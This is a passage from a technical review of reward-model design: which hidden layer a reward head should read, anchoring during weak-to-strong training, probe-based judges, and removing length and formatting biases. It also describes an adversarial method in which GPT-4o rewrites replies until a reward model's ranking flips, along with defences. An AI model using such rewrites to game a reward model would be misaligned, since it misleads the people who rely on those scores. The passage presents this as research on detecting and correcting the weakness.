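| VL-RewardBench, the other 498 pairs | 53.8% | 59.8% | −6.0 |

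The first row shows the benchmark used to choose the layer. VL-RewardBench was not used for that choice, so it gives a better estimate of what a developer would gain on new data. If exactly one of the two heads is right on 20% of the VL-RewardBench pairs, the standard error of the difference is √(0.2 / 1247), or about 1.3 points, and a lead of 2.1 points is only 1.7 standard errors.

The last row follows from the two rows above it. Layer 30 led only on hallucination, where the judge has to notice that a reply misdescribes the image, the same skill that the altered captions train. On general and reasoning questions, the last layer was about six points ahead. The comparison used one training run and nobody predicted this split, but the result suggests that the best layer depends on what the head has to judge.

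In GLM, the earlier layer's lead shrank similarly. Layer 28 beat the last layer by 69.2% to 62.8% on Multimodal RewardBench, but only by 60.2% to 59.8% on VL-RewardBench, a difference of about five pairs. However, the chosen layer beat the last one in all four sizes of Qwen3-VL on all three benchmarks in the study. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be pure chance, even if some of the gaps are small.

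The table covers five categories and omits two others, visual question answering and safety and bias. Li, Fan and colleagues found that the safety category mostly tested reply length. Their 2-billion-parameter head scored 99.8% on it and their 8-billion-parameter head 18.7%, because one scored shorter replies higher and the other scored longer ones higher. Including this category in the overall accuracy could easily have led to choosing the wrong layer.

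Their quick sweep was unreliable in another way. Reading the last token looked better than averaging over the reply for three of the four sizes, but did 7.5 points worse in a full training run. A researcher who uses a fast sweep to shortlist layers should repeat the comparison with fully trained heads, as this team did for the last layer.

#### Two heads with the same score

The layer is only one of the choices that determine what a head learns. Li, Fan and colleagues ranked the altered captions by how much each change lowered the caption's match to its image, as scored by the model CLIP. They trained one head on the quarter of the pairs with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. Both heads read the same layer of Qwen3-VL-2B.

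| Test | One head | The other head |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

The heads score almost the same on the benchmark used to choose the layer, but one scores 6.4 points higher at judging hallucination and the other scores 6.6 points higher on reasoning. A frozen head's direction depends on how the preferred and rejected texts in its training data differ, so changing the training pairs can matter as much as moving the head to another layer.

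Training the backbone can also matter as much as the choice of layer. A head trained on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset labelled by AI models, reached 54.4% on the five categories with the 2-billion-parameter model frozen. Training the whole model on the same pairs raised this to 61.3%, a slightly larger gain than choosing layer 30 gave in the 4-billion-parameter model.

A head can also score lower on a benchmark but choose better from a model's own outputs. Li, Fan and colleagues retrained a head on captions from the model they wanted to improve, labelled by a program that checked whether they mentioned objects missing from the image. The new head reduced the rate of such errors by 5.1 points, but scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.9% for the head it replaced. The same program measured the errors, so the reduction may not extend to other kinds of mistake.

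#### A similar profile in an image generator

*DiT-Reward* (2026) used reward heads on a frozen image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, to predict which of two generated images people would prefer. On the benchmark HPDv3, accuracy rose from 58.7% at layer 0 to 72.0% at layer 24, then declined in the final layers. This supports reading a frozen model before its final layers, but the result comes from single-layer probes on one benchmark, so it can't show whether the same layer would be best on new data.

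### Anchoring the final layer during fine-tuning

The strongest evidence for the final layer comes from text models whose backbones changed during training. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. This setup simulates a future problem, in which people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

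The experiments used three helpfulness datasets, which were HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and the helpful subset of HH-RLHF (called Anthropic Helpful in the paper). The three harmlessness datasets were PKU-SafeRLHF, RAIL and the harmless subset of HH-RLHF. In each experiment, a small teacher was trained on half of one dataset with the true labels. The teacher then labelled the other half to train a student with 8 billion parameters. The student was tested on the source dataset and on the other two in the same category, which it had not been trained on.

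The six datasets differ in topic, reply length and labelling rules. Preferred replies average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. These differences make transfer between the datasets a demanding test of a reward model.

#### How anchoring works

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset pulls the hidden states towards features that are useful only there. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the student for moving away from it:

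loss = preference loss + λ × D

D is the squared difference between the student's and the original's hidden states at a chosen layer, averaged over the reply's tokens and the vector's entries. A larger λ keeps the student's hidden states closer to the original's. After training, the original is no longer needed, and the reward model runs as usual.

They measured success against the teacher. Writing S(X) and T(X) for the student's and the teacher's accuracy on dataset X:

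source gain = S(source) − T(source)

target gain = S(target) − T(target)

net transfer = target gain − max(0, −source gain)

The last formula subtracts any loss on the source dataset from the gain on the target dataset. For example, an ordinary Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 72.68% on that dataset, 3.06 points below the teacher's 75.74%. On the target dataset, UltraFeedback, it scored 67.59%, 0.17 points above the teacher's 67.42%. Its net transfer was therefore −2.89 points.

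High accuracy on the source dataset often did not transfer to other datasets. An ordinary Llama student scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3 but 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, not far above chance. Anchoring the final layer raised these scores to 77.6% and 61.2%. Across all experiments, ANCHOR had the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other training methods.

#### Final against middle layers

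Le and colleagues also tried anchoring two earlier layers, at 50% and 75% of depth. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring the final layer gave a target gain of 8.19 points on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 4.42 for the middle layers. On UltraFeedback, the middle layers were slightly ahead, at 8.22 to 7.93. These are the accuracies behind those gains, together with two further experiments on Qwen:

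| Student and source | Test data | Middle layers anchored | Final layer anchored | Lead of final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 76.17% | 77.60% | +1.43 |
| | Anthropic Helpful | 57.38% | 61.15% | +3.77 |
| | UltraFeedback | 72.11% | 71.82% | −0.29 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 77.64% | 77.84% | +0.20 |
| | Anthropic Helpful | 65.05% | 65.22% | +0.17 |
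| | HelpSteer3 | 69.01% | 70.49% | +1.48 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 75.05% | 76.07% | +1.02 |
| | Anthropic Helpful | 55.43% | 56.82% | +1.39 |
| | UltraFeedback | 71.73% | 72.11% | +0.38 |

The final layer did better in eight of the nine comparisons, and its average lead on new datasets was just over one point. Several differences are tiny. The middle layers' only win was by five of UltraFeedback's 1,728 test pairs, and one of the final layer's wins was by 0.17 points, or four of Anthropic Helpful's 2,332 pairs. The clearest result is for the first student on Anthropic Helpful, where the final layer led by 3.77 points, or 88 pairs.

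Both versions in this experiment have the reward head on the final layer, so the experiment doesn't test where to put the head. Anchoring the middle layers keeps them close to the original model but lets every later layer change before the head reads the result. Anchoring the final layer directly protects the features that the head uses, so it would have an advantage even if an unanchored middle layer were a better place for the head.

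The choice of λ may also favour the final layer in this comparison. Le and colleagues chose λ for their default version, which anchors the final layer, then used the same value for the middle layers. Hidden states usually grow with depth, so the same relative change produces a smaller squared difference in the middle layers, and their anchor may have been weaker as a result.

Still, the result is evidence against a strong version of the case for middle layers, because staying close to the original final hidden states should not have helped if they were a poor basis for judging replies. The anchored models also kept more preference information in a form that a linear head could use. When Le and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the trained students, using the true HelpSteer3 labels, anchoring raised the probes' accuracy over ordinary training by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic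 Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback.

Most of the loss from changing datasets remained whichever layer was anchored. Even 8-billion-parameter models trained on true labels from a different dataset did 5.2 points worse, on average, than models trained on true labels from the dataset being tested. The average difference between anchoring the middle layer and anchoring the final layer was about a fifth of that. A developer who can add suitable training data may gain more from doing so than from changing the layer.

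### Judges that use intermediate layers

Other studies examined language models prompted to judge text, and many report that the hidden states contain better judgments than the model's written verdict. This finding does not by itself favour middle layers, though it is often cited as if it did, because a probe on any layer, including the last, can outperform the written verdict.

#### Combining score predictions across layers

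*Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces LAGER, a method for when a model is asked to rate a reply with a number. LAGER applies the model's unembedding at every layer to get a score for each possible rating. It takes a weighted sum of each rating's scores across layers, converts the sums into probabilities and reports the average rating under those probabilities. If the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the result is 4.1.

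On three benchmarks, LAGER's rank correlation with human ratings was up to 7.5% higher than that of the best alternative. LAGER combines layers, so this result can't show how well any single layer would do.

In slides about the work, Lai and colleagues report a layer-by-layer analysis in which scores from middle-to-upper layers often agreed with people better than scores from the final layer did. The comparison slightly favors the final layer, because the unembedding was trained to read that layer. One exception to the pattern is InternLM, where leaving out the aggregation sometimes gave better results when all layers had fixed weights.

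#### Probes for subjective quality

*JudgeBreak* compares linear probes with reward models and language-model judges in 95 settings, including creative writing, summarisation and safety. Probes on Qwen3-32B reached an average accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or a zero-shot GPT-5.4 judge. Because this comparison is between kinds of judge, the eight-point lead does not show which layer is best to read. The probes also learned from labelled examples of each task through cross-validation, while a zero-shot judge is given none.

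Probes won in only 43 of the 95 settings, so much of their lead on average must come from tasks where the other judges did very badly. On creative writing with expert labels, probes were right 96% of the time and reward models only 11% to 15%. The reward models' accuracy was far below chance, so they had evidently learned to give higher scores to writing the experts disliked.

*JudgeBreak* separately attributes an average gain of eight points to layer selection, the same size as the lead over other judges. This gain is more relevant to where the reward head should go. It would be strong evidence for moving the head if the baseline were the final layer, but much weaker evidence if the baseline were an average across layers, which could include poor early ones. The best layers also differed between architectures, so a developer can't copy a layer number from one model to another.

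#### Small models judging reasoning

In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four small models to predict how DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, would rate solutions to mathematics and science problems. For each of 30 tasks, their method, INSPECTOR, chose among layers, ways of combining tokens and types of classifier.

None of the 30 winning probes used the final layer. Among the 26 that used a single layer, the median relative depth was about 0.55. Some of the test sets were tiny, which weakens what looks like strong support for the middle layers. For fluency on the GSM8K mathematics problems, the balanced dataset had only 85 examples, 17 of them for testing, so one more correct answer would have raised accuracy by almost six points. The layers chosen for this task included layer 1, which may well be noise.

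The probes on the selected layers of Qwen3-1.7B transferred poorly to new data. They classified solutions as high or low quality, and their F1 score, averaged over ten comparisons, fell from 80.5% on the dataset they were trained on to 45.6% on another set of mathematics problems. Always answering "low" would have scored 45%, because 60% of the examples in each balanced dataset counted as low quality. The study did not run the same transfer test on final-layer probes, so they might have done just as badly.

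#### Fifty judges, read at every layer

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 50 language-model judges. On two tasks, the judges rated single replies in Indian languages against a written standard. The layer that performed best on separate data beat the final layer in 52% of judges on one task and 50% on the other, about what chance would give.

Both layers had the same treatment, so the comparison seems well controlled, but neither layer predicted human ratings. On the first task, the average rank correlation with those ratings was −0.006 for the final layer and −0.005 for the best layer. The second task's correlations were also close to zero. The tie is therefore not evidence against middle layers in cases where a layer can predict the ratings.

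Including the earlier layers produced much larger gains in comparisons of pairs of replies. On LLMBar, a benchmark where the worse reply often looks better, a reader that used every layer chose the better reply 73.8% of the time, compared with 58.2% for one that used only the final layer. On RewardBench 2, the figures were 82.8% and 70.7%. The gains nearly vanished on benchmarks where reply length did not predict the label.

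These figures don't compare the final layer on equal terms either. The readers received one number per layer, measuring how strongly that layer supported each verdict, so in a 40-layer model the full reader had 40 numbers and the final-layer reader had one. A fair comparison would give each reader the whole hidden state from a single layer. Length may also explain some of the gain, since a classifier given only the length of the replies reached 80% on LLMBar and 96% on RewardBench 2.

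Mukherjee and Sitaram found a similar contrast in trained reward models. The reward had a rank correlation of 0.055 with human labels, while the best middle layer reached 0.355. The reward models had almost completely failed on this data, so the result may not apply to data they handle well. Picking the best layer after seeing the results also inflates the difference. The finding conflicts with MRMBench, where the top layer did best among the four tested in each reward model.

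Probes trained on hidden states did not transfer easily between benchmarks. When Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe on LLMBar and applied it unchanged to RewardBench 2, it fell 29 points short. Training on several datasets together worked better, gaining about three points on a held-out dataset.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined two models as they rated summaries and found that most of the features that distinguished good summaries from bad ones were in later layers rather than middle ones. Probes on a few dozen of these features predicted expert ratings better than the models' own scores in seven of eight cases. The paper doesn't compare a later layer with the final one.

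### The comparisons sorted

Three design choices determine how useful an experiment is for deciding whether to move a reward head. Freezing the backbone separates the effect of the layer from changes during training. Evaluating on a new dataset tests transfer. Giving the final layer the same kind of probe, the same extra features and as many labels as the middle layer separates the effect of the layer from the effect of those additions.

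| Study | Frozen backbone? | New dataset? | Final layer treated equally? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Fan and colleagues, Multimodal RewardBench | Yes | No, it chose the layer | Yes | Earlier layer ahead by 5.8 points in Qwen3-VL-4B |
| Li, Fan and colleagues, VL-RewardBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Earlier layer ahead by 2.1 points in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.4 in GLM |
| *DiT-Reward* | Yes | One benchmark | Yes | Peak at layer 24, then a decline |
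| Le and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, for anchoring | Anchoring the final layer better in 5 of 6 transfers |
| Lai and colleagues, single layers | Yes | No training needed | Yes | Middle-to-upper layers often ahead |
| *JudgeBreak* | Yes | No, cross-validation | Not in the comparison between judges | Layer selection adds 8 points on average |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in one test | No | Chosen probes near the level of constant guessing |
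| Maiya and colleagues, layer sweep | Yes | No | Yes | Level from mid-depth to the last layer |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram, single replies | Yes | No, same tasks | Yes | A tie, with almost no signal at either layer |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram, pairs | Yes | No | No, one feature against many | All layers together ahead by 16 and 12 points on two benchmarks |

Only the second row has all three properties. It supports a small advantage for a layer in the upper third of a frozen vision-language model, on a benchmark where most questions are about hallucination. That advantage is similar in size to the gains of half a point to three points in the transfer tests of safety probes.

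The evidence for text reward models is less direct. None of the studies in the table uses human preferences to fit the same linear head to a middle layer and the final layer of a frozen text model, then compares the two on several new preference datasets. The results from text models make an advantage for the middle layer plausible, but they don't show how large or consistent it would be.

The evidence for middle layers is even weaker when the backbone is trained along with the head. The final layer can then adapt to the task, and anchoring it seems to help more than anchoring earlier layers. A developer who trains the whole backbone has little reason to move the head to a middle layer without a direct test. With a frozen backbone, trying several layers takes little compute and may well be worthwhile.

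### Why an earlier layer might work better

#### Specialisation near the output

Lai and colleagues attribute their results to the last layers being specialised for next-token prediction, which is the main argument against reading the final layer. This explanation is also consistent with earlier layers outperforming the last ones in Qwen3-VL, where the model was frozen and its last layers could not adapt to judging.

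The image generator in *DiT-Reward* doesn't predict the next token, yet its final layers were also worse for predicting preferences. Perhaps the last layers of many generative models specialise in producing their particular output, whether a word or an image. Skean and colleagues' results complicate this explanation, because most of their image models kept improving up to the last layer.

The final hidden state can still be useful to a reward head despite its specialisation. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared a linear head with an implicit reward read from the same model's token probabilities. With the same training data and loss, the linear head generalised better, especially when the wording changed. Some of the trouble may therefore come from reading a judgment through token probabilities, which a new linear head on the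 final layer avoids.

#### Overfitting during fine-tuning

A reward model can also lose general features while training on one dataset. This fits Le and colleagues' finding that limiting changes to the final hidden state improved transfer. It can't explain why an earlier layer does better in a frozen model, because the backbone doesn't change.

A head on a middle layer might not prevent this problem. Layers above the head would no longer affect the reward, so they couldn't overfit, but the layers below would still receive the full training signal and might change more to make up for the missing ones. In the students that Le and colleagues trained, the hidden states moved away from the originals in the middle layers as well as the final ones. Their strongest anchor kept the hidden states closest to the originals but gave lower accuracy than a weaker anchor.

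#### Choosing the layer on similar data

Some of the advantage reported for earlier layers arises because researchers pick the highest-scoring layer and the scores are noisy. With thousands of pairs, picking the best of 36 scores should add only a point or two, which can't explain the whole 5.8-point lead in Qwen3-VL-4B.

A more likely reason for the drop to 2.1 points is that the layer really was better on the benchmark used to choose it, but less so on other tasks. The last layer's lead on general and reasoning questions supports this. If so, a larger validation set from the same source would give a more precise estimate of the best layer for that source, but wouldn't solve the problem.

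These explanations are compatible, and one experiment could show how much each contributes by training four reward models on the same text preferences, with the head on a middle or the final layer and the backbone frozen or trainable. If specialisation is the main cause, the middle layer should outperform the final layer on new datasets when the backbone is frozen, and lose most of that advantage when it is trainable. If overfitting matters more and a lower head limits it, the middle layer should do better only when the backbone is trainable. Choosing the layer once on the source data and once on several other datasets would show how much of any advantage depends on the data used to choose it.

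## Building a reward model from internal features and checking it

Until someone trains those four reward models, a developer has to choose a design based on partial evidence. In some of the experiments below, the choice of layer mattered less than the training labels or the tokens that the head reads.

### Freezing, adapting or training the backbone

Comparing many layers takes little computation if the backbone is frozen. Training the whole backbone takes far more, but it can raise accuracy; it did so by about seven points in Li, Fan and colleagues' smallest vision-language model. A compromise is to adapt the backbone to preference data, freeze it, and then fit new heads to its hidden states.

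Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, give a recipe for this compromise. They used the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, which both have 36 layers:

1. Train a standard reward model on 95,017 preference pairs, with the head on the final layer and LoRA matrices adapting the backbone. Then freeze the backbone.
2. Have two strong language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, rate both replies in 9,400 of those pairs from 1 to 5 for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. Average the two models' ratings.
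3. At layers 10, 15, 21, 26, 31 and 36, save the hidden state of the end-of-turn token and the mean hidden state of the reply's tokens. Join these 12 vectors into one vector z and standardise every entry.
4. Fit a linear head for each of the five qualities, with score = 1 + 4σ(w·z + b), and use the average of the five scores as the reward.

In the smaller model, z has 30,720 entries, but there are only 18,800 rated replies. To limit overfitting, Wang, Wu and colleagues stopped training each head once its error no longer fell on 600 separate pairs, whose questions did not appear in the training data.

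They compared the result, ProbeRM, with other reward models, including an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with a single conventional head:

| Benchmark | ProbeRM, 4B | ProbeRM, 8B | Skywork, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| JudgeBench (correct and incorrect answers) | 61.5% | 65.3% | 60.8% |
| RM-Bench (varied length and formatting) | 73.0% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| Replies from educational apps | 61.5% | 64.4% | 56.5% |
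| Average | 66.0% | 68.1% | 64.7% |

The educational data are the most useful test of transfer to human preferences. Teachers chose the better reply in each of 1,000 pairs from real applications, and ProbeRM was not trained on any of these pairs.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also removed or changed one part of the design at a time and recalculated the four-benchmark average:

| Version | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
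| Full design | 66.02% | 68.06% |
| Backbone not adapted | 64.68% | 66.00% |
| Standard head from step 1, without the new heads | 61.25% | 62.46% |
| Last layer only | 65.18% | 67.88% |
| End-of-turn token only | 65.31% | 67.68% |
| Mean over the reply only | 63.95% | 65.86% |
| One head, fitted to the average rating | 65.85% | 66.98% |

Adapting the backbone added 1.3 points in the smaller model and 2.1 in the larger one. Even without adaptation, the new heads scored about 3.5 points higher than the standard reward model. But the new heads were also trained on ratings from two much stronger models, so this gap doesn't show that fitting heads works better than training the backbone. A fair comparison would require training the whole backbone on the same ratings.

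Using six layers instead of the last one added 0.84 points in the smaller model and 0.18 in the larger. If only one of the two versions is right on 10% of the items in each benchmark, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about half a point, so the 0.18-point gain could easily be chance. The last layer also had an advantage, because step 1 had trained it to separate preferred replies from rejected ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues didn't report results for a head on a single middle layer, so their results support adding earlier layers to the last one but not replacing it.

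The choice of tokens mattered more. Leaving out the end-of-turn token cost about two points, more than leaving out five of the six layers.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested whether each head measures the quality in its name. They used a language model to make 200 good replies worse in one quality at a time, and had people check the edits. For every quality, the matching head's score fell most. The heads aren't independent, however, because edits that made replies less clear lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86.

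A frozen backbone is a sensible start for a developer with few labels. With tens of thousands of labeled pairs, adapting the backbone first seems worthwhile, and keeping the last layer among the features has little downside.

### Hidden states or sparse features

A head can read the hidden state directly or read features from a sparse autoencoder, which has two parts. For a hidden state h, the encoder calculates how active each feature is, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from those activities:

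f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|f_j|

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most activities to zero. Each column of W_d is the direction that one feature adds to the hidden state. Ideally, individual features correspond to recognisable properties, such as bold text or a warning, so that people can inspect which properties a reward model uses.

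In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a reward model this way without changing the backbone. They passed the last token's hidden state through an existing sparse autoencoder and counted how often each feature was active for preferred and rejected replies. They kept the 128 features most skewed towards preferred replies and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. The reward model multiplies the original hidden state by the directions of those 256 features and passes the results to a small neural network.

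That network has about 132,000 weights, less than 1% of the number of trainable weights in the fine-tuned reward models it was compared with. A linear head on the same hidden state would have 3,585.

For Gemma-2-9B, Liu and colleagues compared several inputs to the head, including the whole hidden state:

| Input | Safety pairs | Red-teaming pairs | Truthfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
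| Hidden state along the 256 chosen directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Hidden state along random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activities of the chosen features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

The sparse autoencoder did not improve accuracy over using the whole hidden state. Random directions were only 1.4 to 2.9 points worse than the chosen ones, so a lot of the preference information must be spread widely through the hidden state.

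Liu and colleagues argue that the sparse reward model's advantage over the dense one appears on new data. In each of five rounds, Gemma wrote a better and a worse answer to each question, the reward model discarded the pairs in which it ranked the worse answer higher, and Gemma trained on the rest. After the last round, Gemma ranked 79.9% of the safety test pairs correctly when the sparse reward model had filtered its training data, and 78.7% when the dense one had. The sparse model also led by 0.9 and 0.3 points on the other two tasks.

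These leads are small. The safety test had 1,000 pairs, so if exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference is one percentage point. Liu and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint by its evaluation accuracy, which adds noise to the comparison. *SparseRM* supports its explanation by showing that training and generated replies have more similar vectors in the sparse space, but high cosine similarity can come from components unrelated to preference.

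According to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), a 2025 evaluation found that sparse features did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines on other probing tasks. A developer who wants accuracy can start with the hidden state and use sparse features mainly for inspection or removing a known bias.

Sparse autoencoders also restrict the choice of layer, because developers need one trained for the layer they want to read. In Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 of 26 did best on average. For Gemma-2-9B, Liu and colleagues had autoencoders for only layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42. Layer 31 did best, but a layer without an autoencoder might have done better.

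### Keeping general features during training

A developer who trains the backbone needs to stop it from losing features that would help on new data. To do this, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the unembedding and added a reward head that reads the same final hidden states. They combined the preference loss with text-generation losses, so the backbone had to remain able to generate text while it learned to score replies. They report markedly better accuracy on unfamiliar tasks and less over-optimisation, in which a policy's reward keeps rising while its replies get worse.

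Liu and colleagues tested this method separately, as a baseline in *SparseRM*. Filtering training pairs with the regularised reward model gave better results than filtering with a standard one in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.7 points.

ANCHOR, the 2026 method that penalises changes to the final hidden states, serves the same goal more directly. It discourages even changes that would not affect the model's writing, which text-generation losses allow.

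Both approaches can preserve unwanted features along with useful ones. Christian and colleagues still found a large difference in values in the two public reward models, even though their training included a loss term to preserve text generation. The method also doesn't remove a preference for formatting. One Gemma reward model trained with hidden-state regularisation was right only 39.1% of the time on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the worse reply has richer formatting.

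### A reward head or token probabilities

Developers can avoid adding a head by using an implicit reward, which compares the probability of a reply under the trained model π with its probability under the original model π_ref:

r = β ln(π(reply | prompt) / π_ref(reply | prompt))

Razin and colleagues explain why this reward can be sensitive to wording. They analysed one small training step with frozen hidden states. If the reward comes from a linear head, the step changes the reward of a new reply in proportion to

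h_new · (h_preferred − h_rejected)

A reply that means the same as the preferred one will often have a similar hidden state, so training on the preferred reply raises its reward too, even if the two share no words. An implicit reward also depends on the particular tokens. Words that could fill the same place compete for probability, so making one more likely can make its synonym less likely. Training on a good reply can therefore lower the implicit reward of its paraphrase.

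In a simple test of this, Razin and colleagues trained reward models with explicit heads and implicit reward models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement. Both kinds were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit heads remained perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

In more realistic tests, they trained all the weights of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The average accuracies were:

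| Training data | Test data | Explicit head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit heads did better with new wording, but implicit rewards scored ten points higher when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, so explicit heads do not always generalise better. The choice of training data also matters. In the last row, training on mathematics did not help either design judge chat and code.

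A model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, although the model couldn't generate a single correct route. This is evidence against a common explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards, which is that the model has to learn to write good replies as well as recognise them.

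The formula for the explicit head also suggests a test for choosing a layer. When the backbone is frozen, paraphrasing a response can change the head's output only by changing the hidden state the head reads. A developer can paraphrase a few hundred validation pairs and check which layer's head keeps most of its accuracy.

### Removing length and other simple biases

A direct way to remove a bias is to find its direction in the hidden states and delete it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, call this mechanistic reward shaping. To find a length direction, they took the difference of means between the final-layer hidden states of long and short correct answers to the same mathematics questions. Scaling it to length 1 gives a direction p. They then replaced each hidden state h with

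h′ = h − α(p·h)p

where α = 1 removes the direction completely. For a linear head, the new reward is

r′ = r − α(w·p)(p·h)

If w·p is 0.5 and p·h is 4 higher for a long answer than for a short one, length adds 2 points to the long answer's reward. Setting α to 1 removes those points. A developer can get the same result by changing the head's weights from w to w − α(w·p)p, so the correction adds no computation when the model runs.

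Fein and colleagues found a length bias in all five reward models they tested. An older model preferred long answers, while several newer ones often ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' training data had been designed to prevent a preference for length, so the correction seems to have gone too far.

Removing the length direction reduced length bias but lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call the corrected models no worse than the originals because they allow a drop of up to five points. That tolerance is generous, since the gains from choosing another layer are often less than five points.

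Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on replies that ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and measured the correlation between the confidence level a model preferred and whether the answer was correct. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. With the correction strength α set to 0.5, the second model kept its original correlation, so the strength of a correction needs its own validation data.

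The method did not work for some biases. On questions the reward models could otherwise answer, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct users or causing other problems. Agreement is more complex than length because a reward model has to judge in each case whether it is justified.

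### Formatting in the early layers

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse features to remove a preference for Markdown formatting, such as bold text and headings. They generated 500 replies in two versions that differed only in formatting, then looked for features that were consistently more active in the formatted version. They set the ten strongest to zero and used the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original hidden state.

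Most of the top 100 features were in layers 1 to 3. The search covered only layers 0 to 9 because the autoencoders were trained on the base model and reconstructed the reward models' later hidden states poorly. Formatting features could also exist in later layers, but early layers are a plausible place to detect symbols such as asterisks.

Across six Llama reward models, the correction had these average effects on RM-Bench:

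| Type of pair | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hard: the worse reply has richer formatting | +7.3 points |
| Normal: both replies have the same formatting | −1.0 |
| Easy: the better reply has richer formatting | −5.1 |

We would expect this pattern from removing a formatting preference, because the reward model loses a shortcut that helped on easy pairs and hurt on hard ones. The small loss on normal pairs is the best estimate of how much the removal damaged the model's judgment of content.

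Sun and colleagues also subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain replies from the hidden states. Average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. They concluded that sparse features are necessary, but the comparison doesn't justify such a strong conclusion. They subtracted the full difference from every reply, even those without formatting, and repeated this at each target layer. In the Skywork model, accuracy rose to 81.5% on hard pairs and fell to 20.8% on easy ones, which suggests that the correction reversed the preference instead of removing it. Fein and colleagues' method removes only as much of a direction as each hidden state contains, and it preserved most of the accuracy without sparse features.

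Developers should also find the features again for each reward model. When Sun and colleagues applied the Skywork model's features to a Tulu model with the same architecture, the Tulu model's average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Features found in the Tulu model itself raised it to 68.1%.

After any removal, a developer should test both helpfulness and harmlessness, because the two can depend on shared neurons.

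### Rankings that change with the wording

A reward model with no obvious length or formatting bias may still change its ranking when someone rewords the replies. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests this on pairs of replies that a reward model initially ranks correctly. The method finds the words that most influence the scores and has GPT-4o rewrite them, for up to 15 rounds or until the ranking flips. On the harmless subset of HH-RLHF, these rewrites flipped 41% of a leading Skywork model's correct rankings.

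That figure comes from a targeted attack, so ordinary paraphrasing would probably cause fewer flips. Some rewrites also changed the tone. In one published example, a sympathetic reply to someone who drinks heavily became a breezier one beginning with "Wow". People might like the new version less, so someone needs to check that people still prefer the same reply.

A classifier trained on sparse features from layer 12 distinguished rewritten pairs from originals with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for one trained on ordinary hidden states. When the replies were rewritten by Claude rather than GPT-4o, the sparse classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5%, so it had evidently learned some features of GPT-4o's style as well as signs of instability.

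Correcting the rankings was harder. The most effective method in the study adds a learned correction to the reward:

r_corrected = r + w·LayerNorm(z) + b

Here z contains the average activations of the sparse features, and LayerNorm rescales them. On the Skywork model, this method repaired 81.3% of the flips caused by added phrases such as "This response is helpful and safe", but only 20.5% of those caused by paraphrasing. It also left 6% of the original pairs with the wrong ranking.

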